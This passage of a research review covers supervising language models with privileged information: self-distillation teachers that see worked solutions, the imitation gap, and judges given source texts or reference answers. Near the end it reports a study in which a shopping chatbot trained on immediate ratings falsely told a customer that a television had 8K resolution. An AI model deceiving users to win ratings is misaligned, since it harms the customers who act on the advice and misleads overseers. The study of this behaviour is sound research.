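4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change.

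No step checks whether the student's final answer is right. If the teacher's preferences are unhelpful, there is no reward to correct them.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) × ln(T(v) / S(v))

T(v) and S(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, and the sum covers every token. Suppose the next token can only be "add" or "subtract". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the student's probabilities change to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when they match the teacher's.

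The loss for an attempt y with N tokens is the average divergence over its positions:

loss = (1/N) Σₙ KL( P(· | question, solution, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ P(· | question, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, explains that training pushes each token up or down in proportion to T(v) − S(v). In the example, the push is +0.4 for "add" and −0.4 for "subtract". The student can therefore learn from every token of a failed attempt. Methods that compare attempts with their group's average, such as GRPO, learn nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails.

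The order of the two models in the formula matters. KL(T ‖ S), called forward KL, penalises the student for giving low probability to any token that the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL, or KL(S ‖ T), lets the student concentrate on just one of those tokens. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, Zhao and colleagues' smallest model improved from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps with forward KL, but only to 37.5% with reverse KL. They also capped how much any one token could add to the loss, because the student and teacher often differed more in style than in the maths.

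### The first results

Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model on problems from three maths competitions. The table shows average accuracy. The columns marked "peak" use the best scores reached during training.

| Model | Before training | Imitating written solutions | GRPO, peak | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
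| 4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Self-distillation clearly beat GRPO only for the smallest model. For the other two, its lead was less than one point. Robert and Qader warn that such small differences are usually noise, because each competition has only 30 problems and a single problem is worth more than three points.

The reduction in generated text was larger. Self-distillation used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. But Robert and Qader cite measurements on the 8B model in which a self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2 seconds at matched budgets.

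### Teachers that read error messages or another model's actions

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that doesn't need worked solutions. In one example, a user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes one that includes n. The user replies, "Don't include n." The teacher then evaluates the student's program with this reply in its prompt, and gives a lower probability to the code that included n.

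In the main coding experiments, the teacher saw error messages and failed tests, along with a successful attempt by the student if there was another one that had succeeded. Unlike a critic, the teacher may use an error message to score the code that caused it, because the teacher is meant to change the student's target. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting updates are biased if the goal is to maximise expected reward.

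On 131 programming problems, an 8B model improved from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. For both methods, the feedback during training came from a random half of the tests used for the final score. After 60 steps, the student scored 39.9% when the teacher saw only error messages and test results, 42.6% when it saw only the student's own correct attempts, and 48.3% when it saw both.

The student can outperform its teacher. Before training, the informed teacher solved 42.5% of the problems, but a student that learned from a fixed copy of it reached 48.8%. The teacher can help with problems it fails to solve, as long as it can recognise what went wrong in the student's attempt.

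Recognising mistakes still takes skill. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and the older Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with it than with GRPO. Each teacher was as capable as its student, but the pattern suggests that a weak overseer would also benefit less from an error message.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) likewise found that models often have to learn how to use privileged information. Its method, π-Distill, trains the teacher and student together with one shared set of weights, so they differ only in their inputs. The teacher sees the actions that a stronger model took on the same task, such as looking up a customer's order, but not the stronger model's reasoning.

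The teacher then attempts the task. It earns a reward for success and pays a penalty if its behaviour moves too far from what the student would do. The student learns from the teacher's attempts. Training maximises a weighted sum of the two goals:

J = α × J_teacher + (1 − α) × J_student

With α = 1, training directly improves only the teacher, although the student may benefit through the shared weights. With α = 0, training focuses on the student.

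On simulated customer service and travel planning, π-Distill did better than the usual approach of imitating a stronger model's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. A stronger model also supplied π-Distill's privileged information, so this result is evidence about transferring skill from a strong model, not about weak supervision.

### The imitation gap

A student that copies an informed teacher may learn behaviour that makes sense only with the teacher's information. In the earlier example, a robot must find a reward of 1 behind one of two doors, and looking first reduces the reward by 0.1. The teacher is given the reward's location and walks straight to it. The student sees two identical doors. The teacher goes left in half the episodes and right in the other half, so the student's best imitation is to choose at random. This earns 0.5 on average, while looking first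 would earn 0.9.

The student can't learn to look by copying the teacher, because the teacher never looks. A student that always guesses has a loss of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 on its first action. Suppose it instead looks 10% of the time and picks each door 45% of the time. Its average reward rises to 0.54, but its loss also rises, to ln(1/0.45) = 0.80, so training would remove the better behaviour.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general result. A student that imitates as well as possible learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student:

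P_student(action | observation) = E[ P_teacher(action | full situation) | observation ]

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between this average and the teacher's own behaviour the imitation gap. In one example, a safe door opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. Behind one of three other doors is a reward of 2, and behind each of the other two is a penalty of 2. The teacher always opens the best door. A student that imitates it picks one of the three at random and loses 0.67 on average, although it could have learned the code by trial and error. Later training on rewards may not fix this, because the student has learned to ignore the safe door. They propose that the student imitate the teacher only where it can predict the teacher's actions, and learn from rewards everywhere else.

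A maths question determines its answer, but a student that can't yet work out that answer may be no more able to infer the teacher's solution than the location of the reward. *OGLS-SD* (2026) argues that a teacher that has read one solution is therefore a poor target, and that an average over many solutions would be better.

A model can learn a hidden rule more easily than a hidden location if the rule is the same every time. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems written in base nine without telling the student about the base. The teacher saw a worked solution to each problem. On this task and another with an undisclosed rule, students learned much more from training on the teacher's text than from training on their own attempts. On ordinary tasks, the source of the text mattered much less.

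### How much students gain without a solution

Self-distillation could improve a model even if the solution didn't help, so experiments need a control that removes the solution but keeps everything else the same, as with the robot controllers' critics and the classifiers' notes. Zhang, Chow and colleagues ran this control in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), using AMPLE-MATH, their set of 5,319 maths problems. Each problem comes with six references, ranging from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning.

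The table shows gains in percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B. The first column covers new AMPLE-MATH problems after 100 steps, and the second covers three maths competitions after 50 steps.

| What the teacher saw | AMPLE-MATH | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| The answer to a different problem | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| The correct answer only | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| A polished solution | +3.1 | +4.9 |
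| The full reasoning | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Training without a reference produced more than half the largest gain on AMPLE-MATH, and a wrong answer worked about as well as no answer. Training with the polished solution gained 1.3 points more than training without a reference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.4. But Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of reference, which made it more likely that they would find a difference by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

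The information given to the teacher made a clearer difference in a second model, SmolLM3-3B. After 50 training steps, the student whose teacher saw the full reasoning scored 2.0 points higher than the student trained without a reference. By 100 steps, both had fallen below the original model, though the one trained with the full reasoning had fallen less.

Training without a reference should do nothing if the teacher and student are identical and have identical prompts. The gains were possible because the teachers' prompts also turned on thinking mode, in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. The students Zhang and colleagues trained answered directly during training but used thinking mode in the final tests. Because both modes use the same weights, a student that learns from a teacher in thinking mode may also get better at thinking, even if the teacher has no extra information.

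Zhao and colleagues had used the same combination in their first experiments. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried other combinations on the same three sizes of Qwen3. The teacher had the full solution in every row of this table.

| Student in training | Teacher | Final test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | Thinks | Thinks | 53.5% | 56.2% |
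| Thinks | Thinks | Thinks | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| Thinks | Answers directly | Thinks | 53.5% | 36.6% |
| Answers directly | Answers directly | Answers directly | 15.8% | 15.2% |

When the two models used the same mode, the gain disappeared. Li and colleagues then repeated the combination in the first row without giving the teacher a solution, and the students averaged 55.4%. The solution therefore accounted for only 0.8 of the 2.7 points gained. The 1.7B model, which had benefited most in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, did slightly better when trained without the solution.

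These controls suggest that much of the original success came from improving access to reasoning skills the models already had. But the content of the reference also seems to have mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced two kinds of reference with equally long ones from other problems, accuracy fell by about two points, though each comparison used only one training run.

### Unrelated solutions, bare answers and the model's own attempts

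Other studies also found that extra text can affect a teacher even when the text contains no information about the problem. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared teachers' probabilities and found that leaving the space for the solution empty brought a teacher about as close to an informed one as filling it with an unrelated solution did. The paper also cites work by Ichihara and colleagues in which students improved when their teachers had seen solutions to different problems.

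A correct answer alone may not be enough for the teacher to find a mistake. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) examined a failed attempt and found that a teacher with only the answer changed its probabilities by similarly small amounts throughout. A teacher that had also read one of the student's correct attempts changed them sharply where the two attempts diverged. Critics that read labelled attempts had a similar advantage over critics that saw only the answer.

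Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, found large gains from the student's own correct attempts. With thinking mode off in both training and tests, an 8B model scored 20.8% before training, 37.2% after training with reference solutions, and 48.8% after training with its own correct attempts. However, the method with its own attempts used eight attempts per problem and the method with reference solutions used one, so the source of the solution doesn't explain the whole difference.

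The same study included training without an answer key, treating the model's most common answer as correct. The 8B model still reached 48.7%, so checking the attempts against the true answers added almost nothing. This suggests the solutions mainly helped the model use skills it already had. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same model scored about 62% on these competitions with thinking mode on and no extra training.

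In another of the paper's experiments, showing the teacher a solution clearly did help. The researchers trained a 4B model for a while, then used it to teach an earlier version of itself. The student scored 23.2% when the teacher saw no solution, 34.1% when the teacher saw one of the student's correct attempts, and 41.3% when the teacher saw one of its own correct attempts. The last two results show that the best solution to give a teacher depends on which model is teaching.

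The gains with thinking mode off conflict with Li and colleagues' results, in which models that answered directly in training and tests didn't improve. The two studies used different training settings, including different limits on attempt length (4,096 and 1,024 tokens), and it isn't clear which differences mattered.

### Losses in models that reason at length

Self-distillation can make a model worse if the student is in thinking mode during training. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models this way, using teachers that had seen full solutions, and each model's average accuracy fell. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%. When they turned thinking off during training for one of the models and back on for the tests, its accuracy stayed the same.

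One comparison suggests that showing the teacher the solution is what made the student worse. A 1.7B student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from a far more capable 8B teacher that saw only the question, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher also saw the solution. Full solutions also lowered performance more than answers alone.

The losses appeared only when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they wrote much shorter answers than the originals and usually did worse. The teachers also wrote short answers when they had the solution, but having it meant their answers were usually right. The trained models learned to write short answers without having the solution.

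Kaur and colleagues attribute the damage to lost opportunities to reconsider. At some points in an attempt, several next tokens are plausible and may lead to different lines of reasoning. The researchers counted a position as a "fork" if the teacher's most likely token had a probability below 25%. When a teacher was given the full solution, forks typically fell from 8.3% to 3.5% of positions. Teachers without the solution encouraged words such as "wait" at points where the student corrected itself, while teachers with the solution discouraged them.

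This resembles the imitation gap. Stopping to check, like looking behind the doors, is useful to a model that doesn't know the answer, but a teacher that has seen the solution has no reason to do it.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) give a closely related explanation, which is that students stop expressing uncertainty. When a 7B model answered 100 maths problems unaided, it used about 13,000 tokens per problem, including 183 words such as "maybe" and "hmm". When it was given the full solution, it used about 1,900 tokens per problem, including only nine of these words.

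Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers, written either unaided or with the solution in view. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2% after training on the others. A model can therefore learn bad habits from correct answers. But the two sets of answers also differed about sixfold in length, so this comparison can't separate the effect of losing expressed doubt from the effect of shorter reasoning.

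Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry experiment, a 7B model's answers were about one-eleventh as long as with GRPO, and its accuracy was more than 20 points higher. Kim and colleagues suggest that brief, confident reasoning works when training and test questions are similar, as they were in chemistry. Maths tests include more unfamiliar problems, on which a model needs to detect its own errors.

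*Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell along with the frequency of words that express doubt or a change of direction. This is only a correlation, and other results cast doubt on whether the loss of these words fully explains the drop in accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiment with thinking mode on for both models, accuracy fell by 2.8 points even though the answers became 18% longer.

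Zhang and colleagues' AMPLE-MATH experiments test this explanation more directly. They also found that training helped when students gave short, direct answers but hurt when they reasoned at length. But the teachers discouraged words of reconsideration in both cases, so this alone can't explain why training hurt in only one. When the researchers stopped penalising these words, the students used them about as often as before and were no more accurate. The students in this test answered directly, so the result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out for students that reason at length.

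Their measurements suggest another possible cause. A teacher with the full reasoning favoured correct attempts over incorrect ones when the student answered directly, but favoured incorrect attempts when the student reasoned at length. The same reference no longer helped the teacher give useful feedback on what the student had written.

Researchers have tried several ways to limit the damage. Kim and colleagues gave the teacher a solution without its long reasoning, which reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reverses the teacher's signal on correct attempts. When the student reaches the right answer using a token to which the informed teacher assigned a low probability, training reinforces that choice as useful independent reasoning. This method requires checking the final answer, which ordinary self-distillation doesn't do.

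The teacher can also change as the student learns. Hübotter and colleagues' student reached 50.6% with a teacher that changed slowly, 48.8% with a fixed one, and only 36.1% with one that always matched the current student. Kim and colleagues, however, got better results with a fixed teacher. Zuin and colleagues' 1,200 training runs may explain the disagreement. Their students learned more as the teacher followed them more quickly, up to a speed that depended on the task and the model, and learned less beyond that speed.

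## Judges shown the source text or the correct answer

A judge uses privileged information more simply than a self-distillation teacher, which influences every token of the student's attempt. The judge compares the finished output with a trusted text, such as a reference answer or the article that a summary is based on.

The debate experiments showed that judges do much better when they can read the article behind a question. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured the value of such information more broadly. On seven public datasets, they changed only the material the judge saw, and kept the judge, its instructions and the scoring the same. The study measures how much judges depend on information. It doesn't directly test whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model, because the researchers did not choose judges weaker than the systems that wrote the outputs.

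### Judging with and without the source

In one example, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system finds three passages, one of which gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but replies that they don't allow it to determine the cost. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts, because a cautious answer looks reasonable when information is missing. The same judge spotted the error once it could read the passages.

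Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had marked as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the documents scored 0.587, and the worst judge with them scored 0.775.

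The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs at least ten times as much to run as the cheapest, but the three judges' scores without the documents differed by only 0.022. Three judges are too few to show that a more capable judge can never make up for a missing source, particularly as a model with wider knowledge could recognise more false claims from memory.

A judge without the source text may flag too many sentences as incorrect rather than too few. On news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the incorrect sentences and only 31% of the correct ones.

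The judge needs only a small, relevant part of the source. Given just the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the full text and raised slightly more false alarms. A document from a different question increased the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9, while the right document lowered it to 7.5.

Some judges had the source text but could not use it well. On summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations out of English, the share of errors a judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it could see the English original.

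The study came closest to testing a weak overseer when it replaced the language-model judge with a small model that can only check whether one statement follows from another. A program combined these checks into a map linking each claim to its evidence. Given the source, this judge found 92.7% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries that paraphrased their source, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones because it couldn't recognise the same fact in different words, even though it had all the information it needed.

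These counts of marked errors are less certain than the main result because a language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Under a stricter matching rule, Gemini found about as many errors without the source as with it.

### Feedback from a judge that can't see the requirements

A model can also use a judge's comments to revise its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, which wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required length or keyword. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the faults it found, the original model revised its response, and a program counted the constraints that the new version met. The uninformed judge saw only the response, not the instruction.

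They repeated the test with factual questions, where the uninformed judge saw the question but not the source, and with arithmetic, where it saw the solution but not the problem.

| | Constraints met | Factual answers right | Arithmetic solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Comments from an uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Comments from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
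| A request to revise, with no comments | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A perfect report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the uninformed judge's comments were worse than no comments. Revision fixed about as many failures with the comments (90) as without them (98), but it broke 331 constraints that had already been met with the comments, compared with 56 without them. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a constraint that the response satisfied. The other 146 were side effects of other changes. In a smaller test with three rounds of comments, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

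The judge was probably more capable than the models it was correcting, but only the models had the instruction, so they had the information advantage. In practice, a judge would usually see the user's request but might not see rules that a developer had set separately. When Kumar and colleagues hid only the constraints from the judge, its comments still caused an 8-percentage-point drop in the share of constraints met.

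Judges with the information did not always give useful feedback. Gemini's informed comments were not reliably better than a bare request to revise on instruction following, and on arithmetic they made results slightly worse. Claude Haiku 4.5's comments improved results on all three tasks when it had the information, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, but made all three worse when it didn't.

Asking for a revision did more harm than uninformed comments only on arithmetic, where it led the models to change 69 of 265 correct solutions to incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check its constraints but has nothing further to consult about a finished calculation, so the request can lead it to change a right answer.

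The researchers drew many of their expectations from Ross Ashby's work in cybernetics, which holds that a regulator can't fully control a system if it sees only the outcomes. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 testable predictions, many with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met their threshold, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The broad contrasts between informed and uninformed judges mostly held, but calculations from theory failed to predict how much a source would help on a particular item. The measured effects are therefore better supported than the theory. The researchers recorded their predictions privately, so outsiders can't confirm when they made them.

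### When a reference answer helps and when it misleads

Many evaluation systems already store a correct answer to each question, so giving the judge that answer is easier than finding the right source text. Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches on news summaries, with a human-written summary as the reference, and on questions with a single correct answer. The table shows balanced accuracy.

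| What the judge also saw | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| The reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the questions, the judge did better with the reference answer than with the source text. Part of the advantage came from matching, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers, 88% with the reference compared with 85% with the source.

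The reference summary alone did not help the judge assess summaries, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it had both. Acceptable summaries of the same article can include different facts, but the judge tended to mark a true sentence as unsupported if the reference left it out. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

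A reference answer therefore works as an answer key only if it rules out every other answer. For a summary, an essay or a piece of advice, it gives the judge one good output but little help in deciding whether a different one is also good. These results come from one dataset of each kind, though they held when Kumar and colleagues repeated the runs twice.

### References written by a stronger model

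*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested references on 14 decision models, including Jev. These models return a probability for each possible verdict in a single step, without writing out their reasoning. Those with published sizes have between 4 and 35 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference for each question, and the decision model then judged only whether a response's final answer agreed with the reference.

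The table shows results for four of the decision models and two frontier judges. On JudgeBench, the judge picks the correct response from two. On RewardBench 2, it picks the best of four, and many of the questions have no single checkable answer.

| Judge | JudgeBench, no reference | JudgeBench, with reference | RewardBench 2, no reference | RewardBench 2, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 79.1% |
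| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 70.0% | 91.4% | 64.3% | 74.1% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | – | 87.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | – | 88.5% | – |

On JudgeBench, 11 of the 14 models scored 90.3–93.4% with a reference, statistically indistinguishable from the two frontier judges. On RewardBench 2, references lowered the scores of the four strongest decision models and raised those of the others, but a checklist of requirements worked better than a reference for 11 of the 14. References did the most harm on tasks that a short answer can't summarise. On questions about following precise instructions, Kev-4B picked the best response 28% of the time with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist and 25% expected from guessing.

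References also removed a bias towards elaborate answers. On a third test, Kev-4B was 26 points less accurate when the more elaborate response was wrong than when it was right. This gap disappeared when the model had a reference.

The JudgeBench result is weaker evidence for weak overseers with privileged information than it appears, because the information came from a stronger model. GPT-5.6 had to solve each problem before the decision model could compare answers, and the best decision models were about as accurate as GPT-5.6 judging the responses itself. Another of Subramanian's comparisons suggests that the reference mainly replaced reasoning that the decision model couldn't do. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family as Kev-4B scored 84.0% without a reference when it could reason before answering, which is not significantly different from Kev-4B's 88.0% with one.

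Having a more capable trusted model write a reference answer for the judge can save money. When 16 responses to a question shared one reference, Jev judged them as accurately as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, at about a sixteenth of the cost. But this method needs a trusted model that can already solve the problem. If the supervised model is more capable than every trusted model, none of them can write the reference, and a reference from a model similar to the supervised one may contain the same mistakes.

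Reference answers can instead come from people, as Krumdick and colleagues studied in *No Free Labels* (2025). A person's answer is also borrowed capability if the person works it out unaided, but it can contain independent information if it is based on a measurement, a record or an outcome that the model never saw. Shi, Liu and colleagues found in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) that references edited by people improved every frontier judge they tried on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons.

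### Judges that write their own references

When no reference is available, the judge can answer the question itself first, as Zhou's judges did. This makes the judge use what it already knows but gives it no privileged information.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges, most of them stronger than the models whose answers they marked. When judges reasoned without a reference on MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Using their own answers as references improved marking only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. This threshold probably differs for other tests.

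Below that level, the judge may write a wrong reference answer and then reject a right answer for disagreeing with it. Zhou found the same weakness in a small judge in experiments with programming problems. Self-written references are therefore least useful when the capability gap is large, which is when an overseer most needs help.

A judge may also form a belief about the answer without writing it down. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge that saw a question and an answer, but no source, flagged 54% of correct answers. When it saw the answer without the question, it flagged only 20%. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to recall its own answer and compare it with the one it was marking, although the instructions also differed slightly between conditions.

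### Judges that override the reference

Such beliefs can interfere even when the judge has a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For each question, the judge graded two responses, one matching the new reference and one matching the original. It was told to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted the first and rejected the second, whatever it believed.

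The table shows how often judges followed the reference on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the wrong reference was an unrelated answer from another question.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B in thinking mode | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Llama did worse than guessing because it often judged by its own answer instead of the reference. GPT-5 mostly avoided this, losing at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. But some larger Qwen models ignored the reference more often than smaller ones, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

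Other tests suggest that the judges' beliefs are the cause. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the wrong reference was the judge's own answer. Judges also followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly, about which they probably had weaker beliefs. Plausible wrong references lowered accuracy less than absurd ones did.

Instructing the judge more firmly to follow the reference helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's loss of accuracy with unrelated references on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because reasoning gave it more opportunity to reject a reference answer that seemed absurd.

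A weak overseer gains most from a reference that contradicts what it believes. If it trusts the reference only when the two agree, it is grading from its own knowledge and loses most of the benefit. Real answer keys do contain errors, so overriding a reference is sometimes right. Lee and colleagues' references were all false, so their results don't show how often a judge would reject a true answer that contradicted its beliefs.

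Judges can also make poor use of a reference they have no reason to doubt. Shi and colleagues gave references written by GPT-4o to 11 less capable judges, which chose the better of two responses on five datasets. With a standard prompt, the judges were right 73.3% of the time using references they had written themselves and 74.0% using GPT-4o's. The researchers then added instructions on how to use the reference, such as checking facts against it and treating extra content as a fault. Accuracy rose to 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without references.

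Weaker judges usually gained more. Mistral-Nemo rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Accuracy also rose on the one dataset of summaries, although Kumar and colleagues' results might suggest that references would reduce it there. One possible reason is that these judges only had to choose between two outputs. A judge that unfairly penalises every departure from the reference may penalise both and still prefer the better one.

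### Training where answers can't be checked

Shi and colleagues then used references to train models on open-ended instructions, for which no program can check the answer. Their method had four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, answered 60,000 instructions, and the smaller model learned to imitate its answers.
2. The smaller model wrote five answers of its own to each instruction.
3. The same model acted as judge. It read DeepSeek-V3's answer as a reference and compared the five answers in pairs.
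4. Training made the answer with the best record more likely relative to the one with the worst. This way of learning from pairs is called direct preference optimization.

The judge was exactly as capable as the model it supervised, and its only advantage was seeing the reference. The scores below come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 or GPT-4o judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

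| Training | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then own judgements, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then own judgements, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement over imitation appeared even when the judge had no references. Adding references raised results by another 2 to 6 points, to the level reached with a reward model trained on preference data. References helped substantially on coding and maths for both models, and less on creative tasks for Qwen, which fits the evidence that they help most when there is one right answer. Another language model did the scoring, and its higher ratings for the new answers don't show that those answers were more accurate.

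When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead, judging with them still beat judging without them, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, but the final AlpacaEval score was much lower, at 44.4. The quality of the references affected both stages of this method, because the model first imitated them and then used them when judging.

A reference can also help a judge work in a language it knows poorly. In *Gained in Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in 18 languages, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge saw an English solution hidden from the model and chose which of two attempts was closer to it in meaning. Each attempt's reward included the share of these comparisons it won, so the model could learn from partly correct attempts even when none reached the right final answer.

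Average accuracy on four tests reached 61.9%, compared with 57.8% when training used only automatic checks of the answer, format and language. All of the gain came from the two maths tests, and accuracy fell slightly on the other two. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the judge from that of its reference. GPT-4o-mini was also not clearly weaker than the model in training.

A judge without an answer key can pass on gaps in its knowledge to the model it trains. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model it trained then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, but the problem was not visible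 in its overall accuracy and refusal rates. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", the model could still answer 94% of the questions correctly.

The model picked up the judges' knowledge far less easily. Training with the answer key, or with a much stronger judge, corrected only about one extra answer per hundred questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question alone. Yue and Vance also tried training with no judge or answer key, by rewarding the answer that the untrained model gave most often. Measured against the answer key, the resulting model earned as much reward as one trained on the key, and it didn't learn to refuse questions about capitals. On these questions, a correct key helped mainly by not teaching the model to withhold what it already knew.

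## Ratings given after the outcome is known

A judge can use a reference answer as soon as it reads an output. For advice, plans and forecasts, the best evidence often comes later, after someone has acted on the output or the event has happened. Hindsight feedback is a rating that someone gives after seeing real or simulated consequences.

Most chatbots learn from ratings given before the outcome is known. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's comparisons supplies the reward. A person who rates advice right after a conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes when raters see the consequences before rating.

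### A shopping assistant that learns to please

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. Option A costs $1,860 and has 8K, option B costs $1,010 with no resolution specified, and option C costs $1,438 and has 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

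The researchers scored each purchase by its true benefit to the customer. A product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so buying A instead of C would score 0.77.

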